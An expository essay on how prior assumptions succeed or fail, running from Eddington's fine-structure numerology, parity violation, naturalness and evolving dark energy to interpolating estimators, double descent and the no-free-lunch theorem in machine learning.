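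Keivan, in *Why Model Design Still Matters in the Age of Scale*, writes that the Titius–Bode rule fitted the data, predicted correctly and was simpler than Kepler's law relating a planet's distance to its period, yet was wrong. Whether it was simpler is debatable, since it needs three chosen numbers and an exception for Mercury, whereas Kepler's law, in the same units, needs no fitted number. More importantly, nothing else in astronomy would have had to change if the rule failed, so nothing else supported it.

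Arthur Eddington tried to do without observation more thoroughly than Kepler had. He had led one of the 1919 eclipse expeditions that confirmed the bending of starlight, and later became convinced that the constants of physics follow from the way we measure and think. He compared the physicist to a man who fishes with a two-inch net and concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. A philosopher could reach the same law by examining the net. In 1929 Eddington applied this to $\alpha$, the strength of electromagnetism. He argued that $1/\alpha$ must equal the number of independent entries in a symmetric table with 16 rows and 16 columns:

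$$\frac{16\times 17}{2}=136.$$

Measurements of $1/\alpha$ pointed to about 137, not Eddington's 136. He soon found a reason to add one, and the magazine *Punch* renamed him Sir Arthur Adding-One. In 1931 Hans Bethe and two friends published a spoof in a German journal that derived 137 from the temperature of absolute zero, −273 degrees, using $273 = 2\times137-1$. The measured value of $1/\alpha$ is now 137.036, not a whole number, and $\alpha$ grows with energy, reaching about 1/128 in collisions energetic enough to make a Z boson. Eddington's argument could produce 137 as easily as 136, so it had an adjustable part, although he did not count it as one.

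### Mirror symmetry

Until 1957 nearly all physicists assumed that the mirror image of any physical process is also possible. They had good reason to, because the assumption explained regularities in the light that atoms emit and had held wherever anyone had tested it.

Doubts about mirror symmetry began with two particles, the tau and the theta, which had the same mass and lifetime. The tau decayed into three pions and the theta into two, and a single particle could not do both if the symmetry held. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang reviewed the earlier experiments and found ample evidence for the symmetry in electromagnetism and the strong force, but none for or against it in the weak force, which causes these decays. They suggested experiments that could settle the question.

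Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues carried out one of the tests of mirror symmetry. They cooled radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, so that a magnetic field could line up the spins of its nuclei, and counted the electrons that came out along the spin and against it. A mirror parallel to the spin axis reverses a nucleus's spin but not an electron's motion along the axis. If nature respected mirror symmetry, the two counts would have to be equal, but many more electrons came out against the spin.

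Richard Feynman had bet against this result at fifty to one. Wolfgang Pauli, writing that January, could not believe that God was left-handed in the weak force alone. Pauli had been right in 1930 to defend energy conservation in beta decay when experiments seemed to contradict it, but he was wrong in 1957 to defend mirror symmetry in the same kind of decay. His confidence did not indicate which principle would hold, but the two differed in their support. Energy conservation rests on a symmetry that every branch of physics had tested, while mirror symmetry was a separate assumption that relativity and quantum mechanics do not require.

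Physicists fell back on a weaker symmetry, under which the laws of physics stay the same if a process is reflected in a mirror and matter is also swapped for antimatter. In 1964, James Cronin, Val Fitch and colleagues found that certain kaon decays violate this symmetry too.

### Naturalness and the missing superpartners

In the effective theories described earlier, small-scale detail has little influence on large scales. The mass of the Higgs particle seems to be an exception. Quantum corrections should add to its square an amount of roughly

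$$\delta m^2 \sim \frac{3y^2}{8\pi^2}\,\Lambda^2 ,$$

where $y\approx1$ is the strength with which the Higgs field acts on the top quark, and $\Lambda$ is the energy at which some deeper theory replaces the Standard Model. If that happens only where gravity becomes strong, at about $10^{19}$ GeV (a proton's mass is about 1 GeV), the correction is some $10^{32}$ times the square of the measured mass, 125 GeV. Another contribution would have to cancel it to 32 digits. Physicists call a theory natural if it needs no such coincidence.

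Similar reasoning had worked in 1974, when Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee inferred from the tiny mass difference between two kaons that an undiscovered quark, charm, should have a mass of about 1.5 GeV. Experimenters found it within months. For the Higgs, the favourite remedy was supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner whose spin differs by one half. The partners' corrections cancel those of the known particles, but only if the partners are not much heavier. In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice calculated that many of the partners should weigh at most a few hundred GeV if one allows cancellations no finer than one part in ten.

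The Large Hadron Collider could easily have made such particles. Its experiments found the Higgs boson in 2012 but have found no partner particles. In the simplest scenarios, they have ruled out partners of the gluon up to about 2,400 GeV and partners of the top quark up to about 1,300 GeV, with weaker limits where the partners have nearly equal masses. The versions of the theory that remain typically require a cancellation of about one part in a hundred.

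This does not refute supersymmetry, because even its minimal version adds 105 parameters to the Standard Model, and the partner particles could be heavier still. It is also unclear how good a prior naturalness was. Sabine Hossenfelder objects that calling a 32-digit cancellation improbable requires a probability distribution over the possible values of the constants, and we have seen only one set of values. Defenders answer that physicists could hardly have made progress if large-scale physics generally depended on delicate cancellations among small-scale details, so an exception would need explaining.

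It is easier to see that a strong prior has failed when it predicts a specific number. The Titius-Bode law misplaced Neptune by more than eight times the earth's distance from the sun, and Wu needed only months to refute the assumption that all weak decays conserve parity. But the expectation of light superpartners allowed a range of masses, which theorists could move upward as the experimental limits rose, much as earlier astronomers could add epicycles to Ptolemy's orbits.

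Even a sharp prior can do harm before anyone tests it. In 1928 Richard Cox and colleagues at New York University scattered electrons from radium twice and saw a difference between left and right. Historians now think this was probably a sign of broken mirror symmetry. Hardly anybody followed it up because nobody was looking for broken symmetry, and physicists didn't discover it for almost thirty years.

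### Is dark energy constant?

Cosmologists are now testing one of their own strong priors, that dark energy has the same density at all times. The standard model of cosmology uses this constant dark energy to explain why the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which two teams discovered from exploding stars in 1998, as Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) recounts. Einstein's equations allow such a term, described by a single number. Particle theorists had no comparable reason to expect the number's value, since crude estimates from quantum theory exceed it by up to 120 orders of magnitude, a much worse failure of naturalness than the Higgs mass.

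To test constancy, cosmologists let the ratio $w$ of dark energy's pressure to its density vary with the size $a$ of the universe, which is 1 today:

$$w(a)=w_0+w_a(1-a).$$

If dark energy has a constant density, $w_0=-1$ and $w_a=0$. A value of $w$ above −1 means the density falls as space expands. In 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) collaboration, which maps millions of galaxies, combined its distance measurements with data from the oldest light in the universe and a large set of supernovae. Changing dark energy fit the combined data better than constant dark energy, at 4.2 standard deviations. If the density were constant, a discrepancy this large would occur by chance about once in 37,000 times.

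Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Supernovae Unite* that recalibrating those supernovae lowered the figure to about 3.2 standard deviations, although the supernova results alone shifted by less than 0.2. Each kind of measurement leaves a different combination of parameters uncertain, so a small shift in one can greatly change the combined result. Their merged sample of 2,884 supernovae gives 3.1 or 3.3, depending on the statistical method, with $w_0\approx-0.86$ and $w_a\approx-0.60$. In *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*, Mukherjee and More (2026) left out the ancient light, added the distortion of galaxy images by intervening matter, and still found a preference of 2.4 standard deviations.

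Bayesian comparisons of the two models are much less settled, because they depend on the prior for $w_0$ and $w_a$. Layton, Hall and Robertson (2026), in *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior*, first spread the probability evenly over $w_0$ from −2 to 0 and $w_a$ from −2 to 2, leaving out combinations in which dark energy would have dominated the early universe. With this prior, the data favour evolving dark energy by 38 to 1 using the original supernovae, but by only 1.4 to 1 using the recalibrated ones.

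The edges of that range are arbitrary, and they directly affect the odds through the Occam factor. DESI's own ranges, which *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded* (2026) lists, run from −3 to 1 and from −3 to 2. Together they cover about two and a half times the area, which would reduce the same 38 to 1 odds to roughly 15 to 1.

Layton and colleagues then tried a prior that Harold Jeffreys devised to avoid such choices:

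$$P(\theta)\propto\sqrt{\det F(\theta)} .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and $F$ measures how sharply the experiment could distinguish neighbouring values of them. The result reversed, with the original supernova data now favouring constant dark energy by 250 to 1 and the recalibrated data by nearly 10,000 to 1. Yet the best estimates of $w_0$ and $w_a$ hardly changed. The data are strong enough to determine which values fit best, whatever the prior, but not whether the extra parameters are worth including.

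Neither prior has much basis in physics. Jeffreys's prior gives the most weight to values with drastic consequences, especially those near $w_0=w_a=0$, where dark energy would thin out like ordinary matter and the expansion would not accelerate. The model in which dark energy changes is therefore penalised for including universes that nobody had proposed. Layton and colleagues say that their result neither rules out changing dark energy nor shows that their prior is right. A theory of what dark energy is would supply a better-founded prior, but cosmologists do not have such a theory.

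Opinion is divided. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. More data are coming from Euclid, a European space telescope, whose first products for cosmological analysis are due in June 2027 (Aussel, 2026, *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*).

### Can a principle be a priori and still be revised?

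Hans Reichenbach, who had attended Einstein's lectures on relativity, argued in 1920 that a principle can be a priori even if physicists later revise it. He thought Kant had treated two meanings of the term as one. A principle might be a priori because it is certain for all time, or because it helps define what counts as an object of knowledge. Relativity had shown that Euclid's geometry is not a priori in the first sense. Reichenbach thought that every theory still needs principles that are a priori in the second sense, which connect its mathematics to things we can measure, and that these principles may change from one theory to the next.

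Michael Friedman revived the idea in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001). Newton's law of gravitation gives the acceleration of bodies towards one another. To test it, we need a definition of acceleration and a frame of reference in which to measure it, and Newton's laws of motion supply both. Without them, the law of gravitation would have no testable content. Friedman concludes that the laws of motion are a priori relative to the law of gravitation, even though Einstein later replaced both.

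Someone who sides with Hume can object that such principles are matters of fact. W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that we test our beliefs against experience as a group, and merely protect some from revision more than others. On that view, Friedman's principles are empirical claims that we are very reluctant to give up. Friedman counts the equivalence principle among those that give Einstein's equations their meaning, yet physicists have tested it by dropping different materials, most recently in orbit, to about one part in $10^{15}$. Friedman can reply that Einstein took a well-tested fact and gave it a new role, as a definition of what it is to move freely under gravity. That seems right about its role, but it doesn't show that our reasons for believing the principle are independent of experience, as rationalists claimed of their own principles.

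The account covers few of the priors in this history. Astronomers could measure planetary distances without believing in Kepler's solids, and Wu could count electrons without assuming mirror symmetry. Both were strong priors about what the world contains, but no other theory needed them to make sense. Absolute simultaneity fits the account better, because without it physicists before Einstein could hardly have said what they meant by the speed of a distant body.

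### Trusting theories without tests

Some current theories make predictions that no foreseeable experiment can test. The best known is string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings and aims to unite gravity with the other forces. Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, argued in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that physicists can still have evidence for it. His reasons are that they have searched hard for alternatives and found none, that earlier theories in the same tradition turned out to be right, and that string theory explains things it was not designed to explain.

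Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger put the first of these arguments into Bayesian form in 2015. Suppose we do not know how many other theories could meet the same requirements. If capable people look for an alternative and fail, it becomes more probable that there are few, and the fewer there are, the more probable it is that the theory in hand is correct. Under fairly mild conditions, the failure must therefore raise the theory's probability. The increase may be tiny, because people also fail to find alternatives when the problem is too hard for them or when they have not looked hard enough. Dawid uses the record of earlier theories to argue that these explanations are less likely. One success in that record is the Higgs particle, which theorists proposed in 1964 and experimenters found 48 years later.

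George Ellis and Joseph Silk warned in 2014 that exempting theories from testing would damage science and public trust in it. Dawid does not propose an exemption, and he regards experiment as stronger evidence wherever it is available. Carlo Rovelli's criticism is more relevant. He argues that theorists have always used such arguments to decide what to work on, but that calling them "confirmation" suggests the near certainty physicists reserve for well-tested theories. Rovelli also counts the absence of superpartners against string theory, since many of its supporters had expected them to appear at the collider. Any track record that includes the Higgs must also include that failure.

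Mirror symmetry is a harder case for the argument that a lack of known alternatives to a theory is evidence for it. In 1955 physicists had no serious alternative to mirror symmetry, and might have taken that as evidence that none existed. Lee and Yang proposed one within about a year, after checking which experiments had actually tested the symmetry.

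## How can a model that fits every noisy data point still predict well?

Modellers can avoid mistakes like the belief in mirror symmetry by assuming less beforehand and leaving more to the data. Deep networks often fit every example exactly and still predict well, despite the usual objection that a model flexible enough to fit any pattern will also fit the noise, as Bishop's ninth-order polynomial did. Mitra's explanation starts from a much simpler method, which provably passes through every noisy point and, given enough data, makes predictions as close as one likes to the best possible.

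### Why fitting noise should ruin prediction

Suppose that each measurement is $y=f(x)+\varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true curve and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If we collected many data sets and fitted a curve $\hat f$ to each, the prediction at a given $x$ would vary from one data set to the next. Its average squared error on a new measurement has three parts:

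$$E\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big]=\sigma^2+\big(E[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2+E\big[(\hat f(x)-E[\hat f(x)])^2\big].$$

The first is the noise in the new measurement, which no method can predict. The second is the squared bias, where bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. (This systematic error differs from inductive bias, although a mistaken inductive bias often causes it.) The third is the variance, which measures how much the prediction depends on the particular data set. Bishop's straight line had a large bias, and the ninth-order polynomial had a large variance. Textbooks advise choosing a model between these extremes.

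The nearest-neighbour rule, a simple interpolating method, shows how fitting noise can harm prediction. It predicts by copying the label (the recorded value or category) of the closest training point. Because it also copies that point's noise, its variance stays at about $\sigma^2$ however much data we collect, and its total error approaches $2\sigma^2$, twice the minimum. Similarly, in classification, if 5 per cent of labels are wrong at random, the rule misclassifies $2\times0.05\times0.95$, or 9.5 per cent, of new cases.

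The standard remedy is to average the labels of the $k$ nearest points, which reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/k$. If $k$ grows with the number of data points, but more slowly, the error falls to the lowest possible value, a property called statistical consistency. But the averaged curve no longer passes through the data points, and statisticians came to think that a good curve should not. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) quotes a textbook that rejects one procedure because it may interpolate the data and "hence is not a reasonable estimate".

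### Networks that memorise random labels

Learning theorists had a more general version of this warning, based on the capacity of a class of functions, which is roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is small compared with the number of examples, every function in the class will probably do about as well on new data as on the training data. Deep networks have enough parameters to fit almost anything, but many theorists hoped that training confined them to a much smaller class.

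Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by randomly labelling the 50,000 training images in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. A network with about 1.6 million parameters learned all the random labels, but it classified only 9.78 per cent of new images correctly, which is no better than guessing. Trained in the same way on the true labels, the network again fitted every training image, but it classified 85.75 per cent of new images correctly. Standard measures against overfitting, such as randomly cropping the images and penalising large weights, raised this only to about 89 per cent.

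The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. A larger network learned 95 per cent of the random labels on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in a thousand categories. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than on real ones. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks could evidently learn a pattern and memorise noise at the same time.

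A class of functions that can fit random labels is too large for the classical guarantee. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) show that no guarantee of the same kind could work for noisy data. If a fraction $q$ of labels is unpredictable, every classifier errs on at least that fraction of new cases. An interpolating classifier makes no errors on its training data, so the gap between its training and test error is at least $q$, however large the data set. It can still predict well without contradicting the classical theorems, which guarantee good prediction when capacity is small but do not imply bad prediction when it is large. Explaining why interpolation can work requires studying the predictions directly instead of inferring their quality from the training error.

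### Passing through the points on narrow spikes

The method that Belkin, Hsu and Mitra analysed, weighted interpolating nearest neighbours, is a small change to ordinary averaging. To predict the label at a new point $x$, we find its $k+1$ nearest training points, at distances $r_1\le r_2\le\dots\le r_{k+1}$. We then average the labels $y_i$ of the first $k$ with logarithmic weights:

$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i},\qquad w_i=\log\frac{r_{k+1}}{r_i}.$$

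A neighbour almost as far from $x$ as the $(k+1)$-th nearest gets a weight near zero. As $x$ approaches a training point, that point's weight grows without limit, so the prediction there must equal the point's label.

Take $k=3$, with neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, labels 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, and a fourth neighbour at 0.4. The weights are $\log 4=1.386$, $\log 2=0.693$ and $\log\tfrac43=0.288$, and the prediction is

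$$\frac{1.386\times1.2+0.693\times0.8+0.288\times1.0}{1.386+0.693+0.288}\approx1.06.$$

A plain average would give 1.00. If the nearest point is only 0.0001 away and the other distances stay the same, its weight rises to 8.29, but the prediction rises only to 1.16, short of that point's label of 1.2. The prediction reaches 1.19 only when the nearest point is about $3\times10^{-15}$ away. The curve passes through every training point, but on spikes so narrow that a new case will almost never land near the tip of one.

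In one of Mitra's illustrations, fifty points scatter widely around a straight line. With $k=20$, the interpolating curve stays close to the line except very near each data point. Bishop's polynomial also passed through every point, but it had to bend everywhere else as well.

Infinite weights are an older idea. Donald Shepard used them in 1968 to interpolate geophysical measurements, and in 1998 Luc Devroye and colleagues proved that one version is statistically consistent. No one had yet shown how fast the error falls.

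### How much data the method needs

The rate comes from working out the variance and the bias separately. The variance is small because the prediction averages the noise in $k$ labels, with weights that are unequal but seldom extremely so. If the training points are spread evenly around $x$, the logarithmic weights follow an exponential distribution. The variance is then about $2\sigma^2/k$ in any number of dimensions, so the spikes only double the variance of a plain average.

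The bias arises because the neighbours are not exactly at $x$. To limit it we have to assume that the true function does not change too abruptly:

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le A\,\|x-x'\|^{a}.$$

The exponent $a$ measures smoothness, and $a=1$ means that the steepness of the function has a limit. This is the method's whole prior, apart from the assumption that new cases come from the same source as the training data. If $n$ points fill a region of unit volume in $d$ dimensions, a ball that contains $k$ of them has a volume of about $k/n$, and so a radius of about $(k/n)^{1/d}$. The squared bias is then about $(k/n)^{2a/d}$. Leaving out constant factors, the error above the unavoidable noise is

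$$\frac1k+\left(\frac kn\right)^{2a/d}.$$

A larger $k$ reduces the variance and increases the bias. The two terms are equal when

$$k=n^{2a/(2a+d)},\qquad\text{which gives an error of}\qquad n^{-2a/(2a+d)}.$$

This falls to zero as $n$ grows, so the method is consistent even though it fits all the noise.

No other method can guarantee a faster rate for all functions of this smoothness. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov were the first to reach this rate with an interpolating method, in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* (2018). Their method averages all the points within a fixed distance. Their result led Belkin, Hsu and Mitra to tighten their own earlier analysis.

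But the best possible rate can still be very slow. Solving for the number of points needed to reach an error $\epsilon$ gives

$$n\approx\left(\frac1\epsilon\right)^{1+d/2a}.$$

For an error of 0.1 with $a=1$, this is about 300 points in three dimensions, a million in ten, and $10^{11}$ in twenty. Statisticians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. It occurs because halving the distance between neighbours takes $2^d$ times as many points.

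We can use the formula above to estimate how many measurements a strong prior saves. Three symmetries reduced the interaction energy of two particles from a function of seven variables to a function of one. Someone who didn't know the symmetries would need about 30,000 measurements to reach an error of 0.1, while someone who did would need about 30.

A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, the red, green and blue values of $32\times32$ pixels. With $d=3{,}072$, the formula requires $10^{1537}$ images. Local averaging can therefore work on photographs only if they vary in far fewer ways than their pixel values allow. Mitra thinks they do, and assumes an effective dimension of about ten. A million examples should then be enough for 90 per cent accuracy, and many fields now have labelled data sets of that size.

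That estimate uses the rate for regression, which predicts a number. Accuracy measures classification, for which the bound in both papers is $n^{-a/(2a+d)}$, the square root of the regression rate. With $d=10$ and $a=1$, an error of 0.1 then requires $10^{12}$ examples, a million times as many. This error means ten percentage points more mistakes than the best possible classifier makes, so the accuracy is 90 per cent only if that classifier makes no mistakes.

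The bound is often too pessimistic, because a classifier only has to put each case on the right side of even odds. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra prove a better rate for problems with few borderline cases. For example, if the share of cases within $t$ of even odds shrinks in proportion to $t^2$, the requirement falls to about $10^7$. So Mitra's million is possible when the categories are clearly separated, but it doesn't follow from the general bound.

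### Double descent

Unlike the nearest-neighbour method, most models have a fixed set of parameters. As engineers add parameters to such a model, its test error often falls, rises to a peak when the model can only just fit all the training data, and then falls again. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent and drew wide attention to it, although researchers had reported the peak decades earlier.

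Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose a doctor wants to predict how ill a patient will become from $p$ measured quantities, such as age and weight, using records of $m$ earlier patients. The prediction is a weighted sum of the quantities, and the $p$ weights are the parameters. If $p$ is well below $m$, no choice of weights fits every record, and much of the noise averages out. If $p=m$, generally only one choice fits every record, noise included. Some combinations of the quantities will have hardly varied among these patients, so fitting the noise requires enormous weights on them. These weights produce large errors for a new patient whose values of those combinations differ from the earlier patients'. Bishop's ninth-order polynomial, with as many parameters as points, was at this peak.

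Once $p$ exceeds $m$, infinitely many choices of weights fit perfectly. A common rule is to take the one whose squares have the smallest sum, known as the minimum-norm solution, and this avoids enormous weights where it can. Mitra (2019), in *Understanding overfitting peaks in generalization error*, derived exact error curves for random inputs when $m$ and $p$ are both large. Noise in the data contributes

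$$\sigma^2\,\frac{m}{m-p}\quad\text{for }p<m,\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{p}{p-m}\quad\text{for }p>m .$$

For 1,000 records the formulas give these values, in which 1 is the unavoidable noise in the new case:

| Parameters | Error from noise, in units of $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|
| 500 | 2 |
| 900 | 10 |
| 990 | 100 |
| 1,010 | 101 |
| 1,100 | 11 |
| 2,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 |

With 10,000 parameters, the model fits all the noise, but the noise barely affects its predictions. Unfortunately, the model also loses most of the signal, because the minimum-norm solution spreads its weights over all the quantities, relevant or not. It captures only a fraction $m/p$ of the variation that a perfect model would predict, so with 1,000 records it misses 90 per cent. As $p$ grows further, the predictions shrink towards zero and become useless.

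The peak is therefore a poor guide to where good prediction begins. In Mitra's model, if the noise is small, good prediction begins when the fitted parameters include all those that matter. If the parameters that matter outnumber the records, good prediction begins beyond the peak, and adding parameters helps because the smaller models had left out something important. If there are fewer of them than records, the best models may lie before the peak, as the textbooks say. Some of the original examples of double descent are also open to dispute. Sterkenburg and colleagues report an argument by Alicia Curth and others that, for several methods other than deep learning, the second descent disappears if one counts the effective number of parameters.

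Linear regression can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well if the inputs vary a great deal in a few directions and only slightly in very many others. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. The fit captures whatever part of the signal lies in the few strong directions and spreads the noise thinly over the weak ones. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) describes such inputs as the standard case in which minimum-norm regression predicts nearly as well as the true weights would, despite fitting the noise. Regression of this kind resembles the nearest-neighbour method, in which a smooth average makes the predictions and narrow spikes absorb the noise.

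The choice among perfect fits also matters. Choosing the fit whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values, rather than the smallest sum of squares, favours solutions with many weights at zero. When only a few parameters matter and there is little noise, Mitra finds a wide range of model sizes for which minimising the absolute values predicts well and minimising the squares predicts badly. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so they differ only in their inductive bias.

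### Two costs of interpolation

Even a consistent interpolating method can't extrapolate, and more data from the same source won't fix this. Outside the range of its data, the nearest neighbours are always the points at the edge, so the prediction levels off. In Mitra's example with fifty points, the true line keeps rising where the data end, but the fitted curve goes flat. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so a forecaster who relied on this method could never predict record-breaking heat. Deep networks are not simple averages of labels, but they also often fail outside their training data. Mitra mentions the commercial systems that began to malfunction in 2020, when the pandemic suddenly changed how people behaved.

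The other drawback is that the classifier still makes errors near mislabelled points. Suppose someone has labelled one photograph of a cat as a dog. An interpolating classifier must repeat the mistake on that photograph, and the nearest-neighbour method repeats it for any image close enough for the wrong label to outweigh the others. This region is tiny. In two dimensions with $k=20$, it typically extends about 1/13,000 of the distance to the twenty-first neighbour if the other 19 labels are right.

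Belkin, Hsu and Mitra prove that if every label has some chance of being wrong, such regions eventually appear arbitrarily close to every input. But their total volume shrinks toward zero, so a randomly chosen input will almost certainly fall outside them. In the version with infinite weights that Devroye and colleagues studied, the prediction at any given point never settles, because new data keep making it wrong from time to time, though ever more rarely.

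Deep networks make similar errors, known as adversarial examples. Changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it. Random changes rarely have this effect, but a deliberate search finds one that works for almost any picture, as one would expect if small regions of error were everywhere. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra suggest that interpolation may be the cause. However, their theorem applies to unlimited data with label noise everywhere. With 50,000 images in a space of 3,072 dimensions, most pictures are far from any mislabelled one, so the theorem does not show that mislabelled images cause the errors found in practice.

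### Does the theorem explain deep networks?

Mitra attributes the success of deep networks to the same phenomenon seen in the nearest-neighbour method, but acknowledges that nobody had proved it for networks. Unlike the nearest-neighbour method, a network of fixed size can't go on interpolating as the data grow without limit, because it has too few parameters. Its predictions also aren't local, since one connection can affect the output for every input. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra note that nearest-neighbour methods rarely perform best in practice.

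Theorists have made most progress with extremely wide networks, which behave during training much like kernel machines, an older and simpler method. A kernel machine measures the similarity of inputs with a fixed formula, the kernel. The interpolating version returns the function with the smallest norm, usually the smoothest, among those it can build that fit the data exactly.

When the number of input dimensions is fixed, most results count against Mitra's explanation. The simplest case is a network with two layers and a single input. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the corresponding kernel machine roughly joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. The noise in each line has variance $\sigma^2$ at the data points and $\sigma^2/2$ halfway between them, with an average of $\tfrac23\sigma^2$. More data bring the points closer together but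 do not reduce this average, so the method is inconsistent.

*On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) proved that interpolation is inconsistent for a broad class of kernels, including the widely used Gaussian kernel. *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly* (2023) extended this result to the kernels of wide neural networks.

Higher dimensions reduce the damage from noise. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra also studied a counterpart of joining points with straight lines, in which one divides the space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with data points at the corners. As the data grow, the error above the minimum falls to at most

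$$\frac{2}{d+2}\,\sigma^2 .$$

This is two thirds of the noise variance in one dimension, a sixth in ten, and about 2 per cent in a hundred. It shrinks as the dimension $d$ grows because each prediction averages the values at $d+1$ corners. In ten dimensions, one mislabelled corner causes errors in only one part in 1,024 of its cell with this method, compared with about a tenth with the nearest-neighbour rule. But the curse of dimensionality remains, because the number of points needed to make the cells small grows exponentially with dimension.

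Kernel machines can become fully consistent if the number of dimensions grows along with the data. *The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions* (2024) assumes the number of data points grows as a power $\gamma$ of the dimension. For functions with some smoothness, interpolation is then consistent unless $\gamma$ is a whole number. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) observes that almost all proofs for actual neural networks make the stronger assumption that there are far more dimensions than data points. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images and only 3,072 dimensions, so those proofs don't cover it.

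In a fixed number of dimensions, the proven exceptions involve special designs. *Mind the spikes* (2023) made kernel interpolation harmless by adding a narrow spike to the kernel. The equivalent change to a neural network adds tiny, rapid ripples to its activation function, the rule that turns each unit's input into its output. Networks with these ripples fitted small, low-dimensional data sets exactly and still predicted well, but standard activation functions lack them. In *Consistent Interpolating Ensembles via the Manifold-Hilbert Kernel* (2022), Wang and Scott also used infinite weights to build a consistent interpolating classifier from many simple ones.

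Such explicit spikes are not always necessary. In *Harmless interpolation in regression and classification with structured features*, McRae, Karnik and colleagues (2022) proved that interpolation can be harmless for sums of sine and cosine waves, even with a single input variable. The number of waves must grow at least as the square of the number of data points, and most of the signal must lie in the few waves that the method favours. They also found cases in which an interpolating model becomes an excellent classifier although its numerical predictions stay poor. Image recognition is a classification task, so regression results may understate how well networks perform.

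In experiments, real networks do less well than the word "benign" suggests. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) distinguishes three outcomes when a model exactly fits a growing amount of noisy data. The error may fall to the minimum, settle above it, or become as bad as having no model. Deep networks trained on images showed the middle outcome, tempered overfitting, which is consistent with the steady rise in error that Zhang and colleagues saw as they randomised more labels. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) defines benign overfitting as a property of a sequence of ever larger learning problems, so the term cannot strictly apply to a single trained network.

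Tempered overfitting can do little harm when labels are nearly clean. Even doubling the unavoidable error, as the nearest-neighbour rule can, then adds only a few percentage points to the error rate. A network can therefore be very useful without being consistent, so its success does not show that it works as the theorem describes. Still, the theorem establishes that a perfect fit to noisy data is not in itself a reason to expect bad predictions.

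Fitting every data point is no reason to expect good predictions either. In the CIFAR10 experiment, Zhang and colleagues also trained a network of about the same size, 1.7 million parameters, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Like the first network, it fitted all the true training labels without any measures against overfitting, but it classified only 52 per cent of new images correctly, compared with the first network's 86 per cent. Some theorists attribute such differences to a preference for simple functions, which Wilson considers the main reason that overparameterised models generalise. Whatever the right description, the two networks were trained on the same images and fitted them equally well, so the gap must come from how their designers arranged the layers.

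## How weak are the priors of large networks, compared with those of a brain?

Mitra describes the priors of deep networks as weak, and in one sense they are, because nobody tells such a network what a cat looks like. But designers choose the arrangement of the layers before training, and that choice made a difference of 34 percentage points between Zhang and colleagues' two networks. To judge how weak these priors are, we can first compare them with those of a learner that has no preferences at all.

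### Learning without preferences

Take a function of three inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. There are eight combinations of inputs, and the function gives 0 or 1 for each, so there are $2^8=256$ such functions. Suppose a learner sees the correct output for every combination except 011 and 110, and in all six cases the output equals the first input. Most people would expect this rule to continue, giving 0 for 011 and 1 for 110. But four of the 256 functions agree with the six observations, one for each way of filling the two gaps. The table compares someone who follows the rule with a contrarian who always predicts the opposite:

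| True outputs for 011 and 110 | Mistakes by the rule-follower | Mistakes by the contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both average one mistake in two predictions. Every other way of guessing does equally well, because half of the functions that fit the data disagree with any given prediction. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in a general form in 1996. In the version that *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives, all functions are equally probable and there are $|Y|$ possible outputs. Every learning algorithm then has the same expected error on cases it has not seen:

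$$\frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|},$$

which is one half when there are two outputs.

The theorem assumes that all functions are equally probable, and almost all functions are noise. With 20 inputs instead of three, a function is a table of about a million 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity of such a table is the length of the shortest program that prints it. There are far fewer short programs than tables, so fewer than one table in $10^{29}$ has a program even 100 bits shorter than itself. A world in which every function was equally probable would have almost no patterns to learn. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) therefore concludes that the theorem's practical relevance depends on how well a learner's inductive bias matches the problems that actually arise. Any learner that reliably does better than guessing must have a bias that suits its data.

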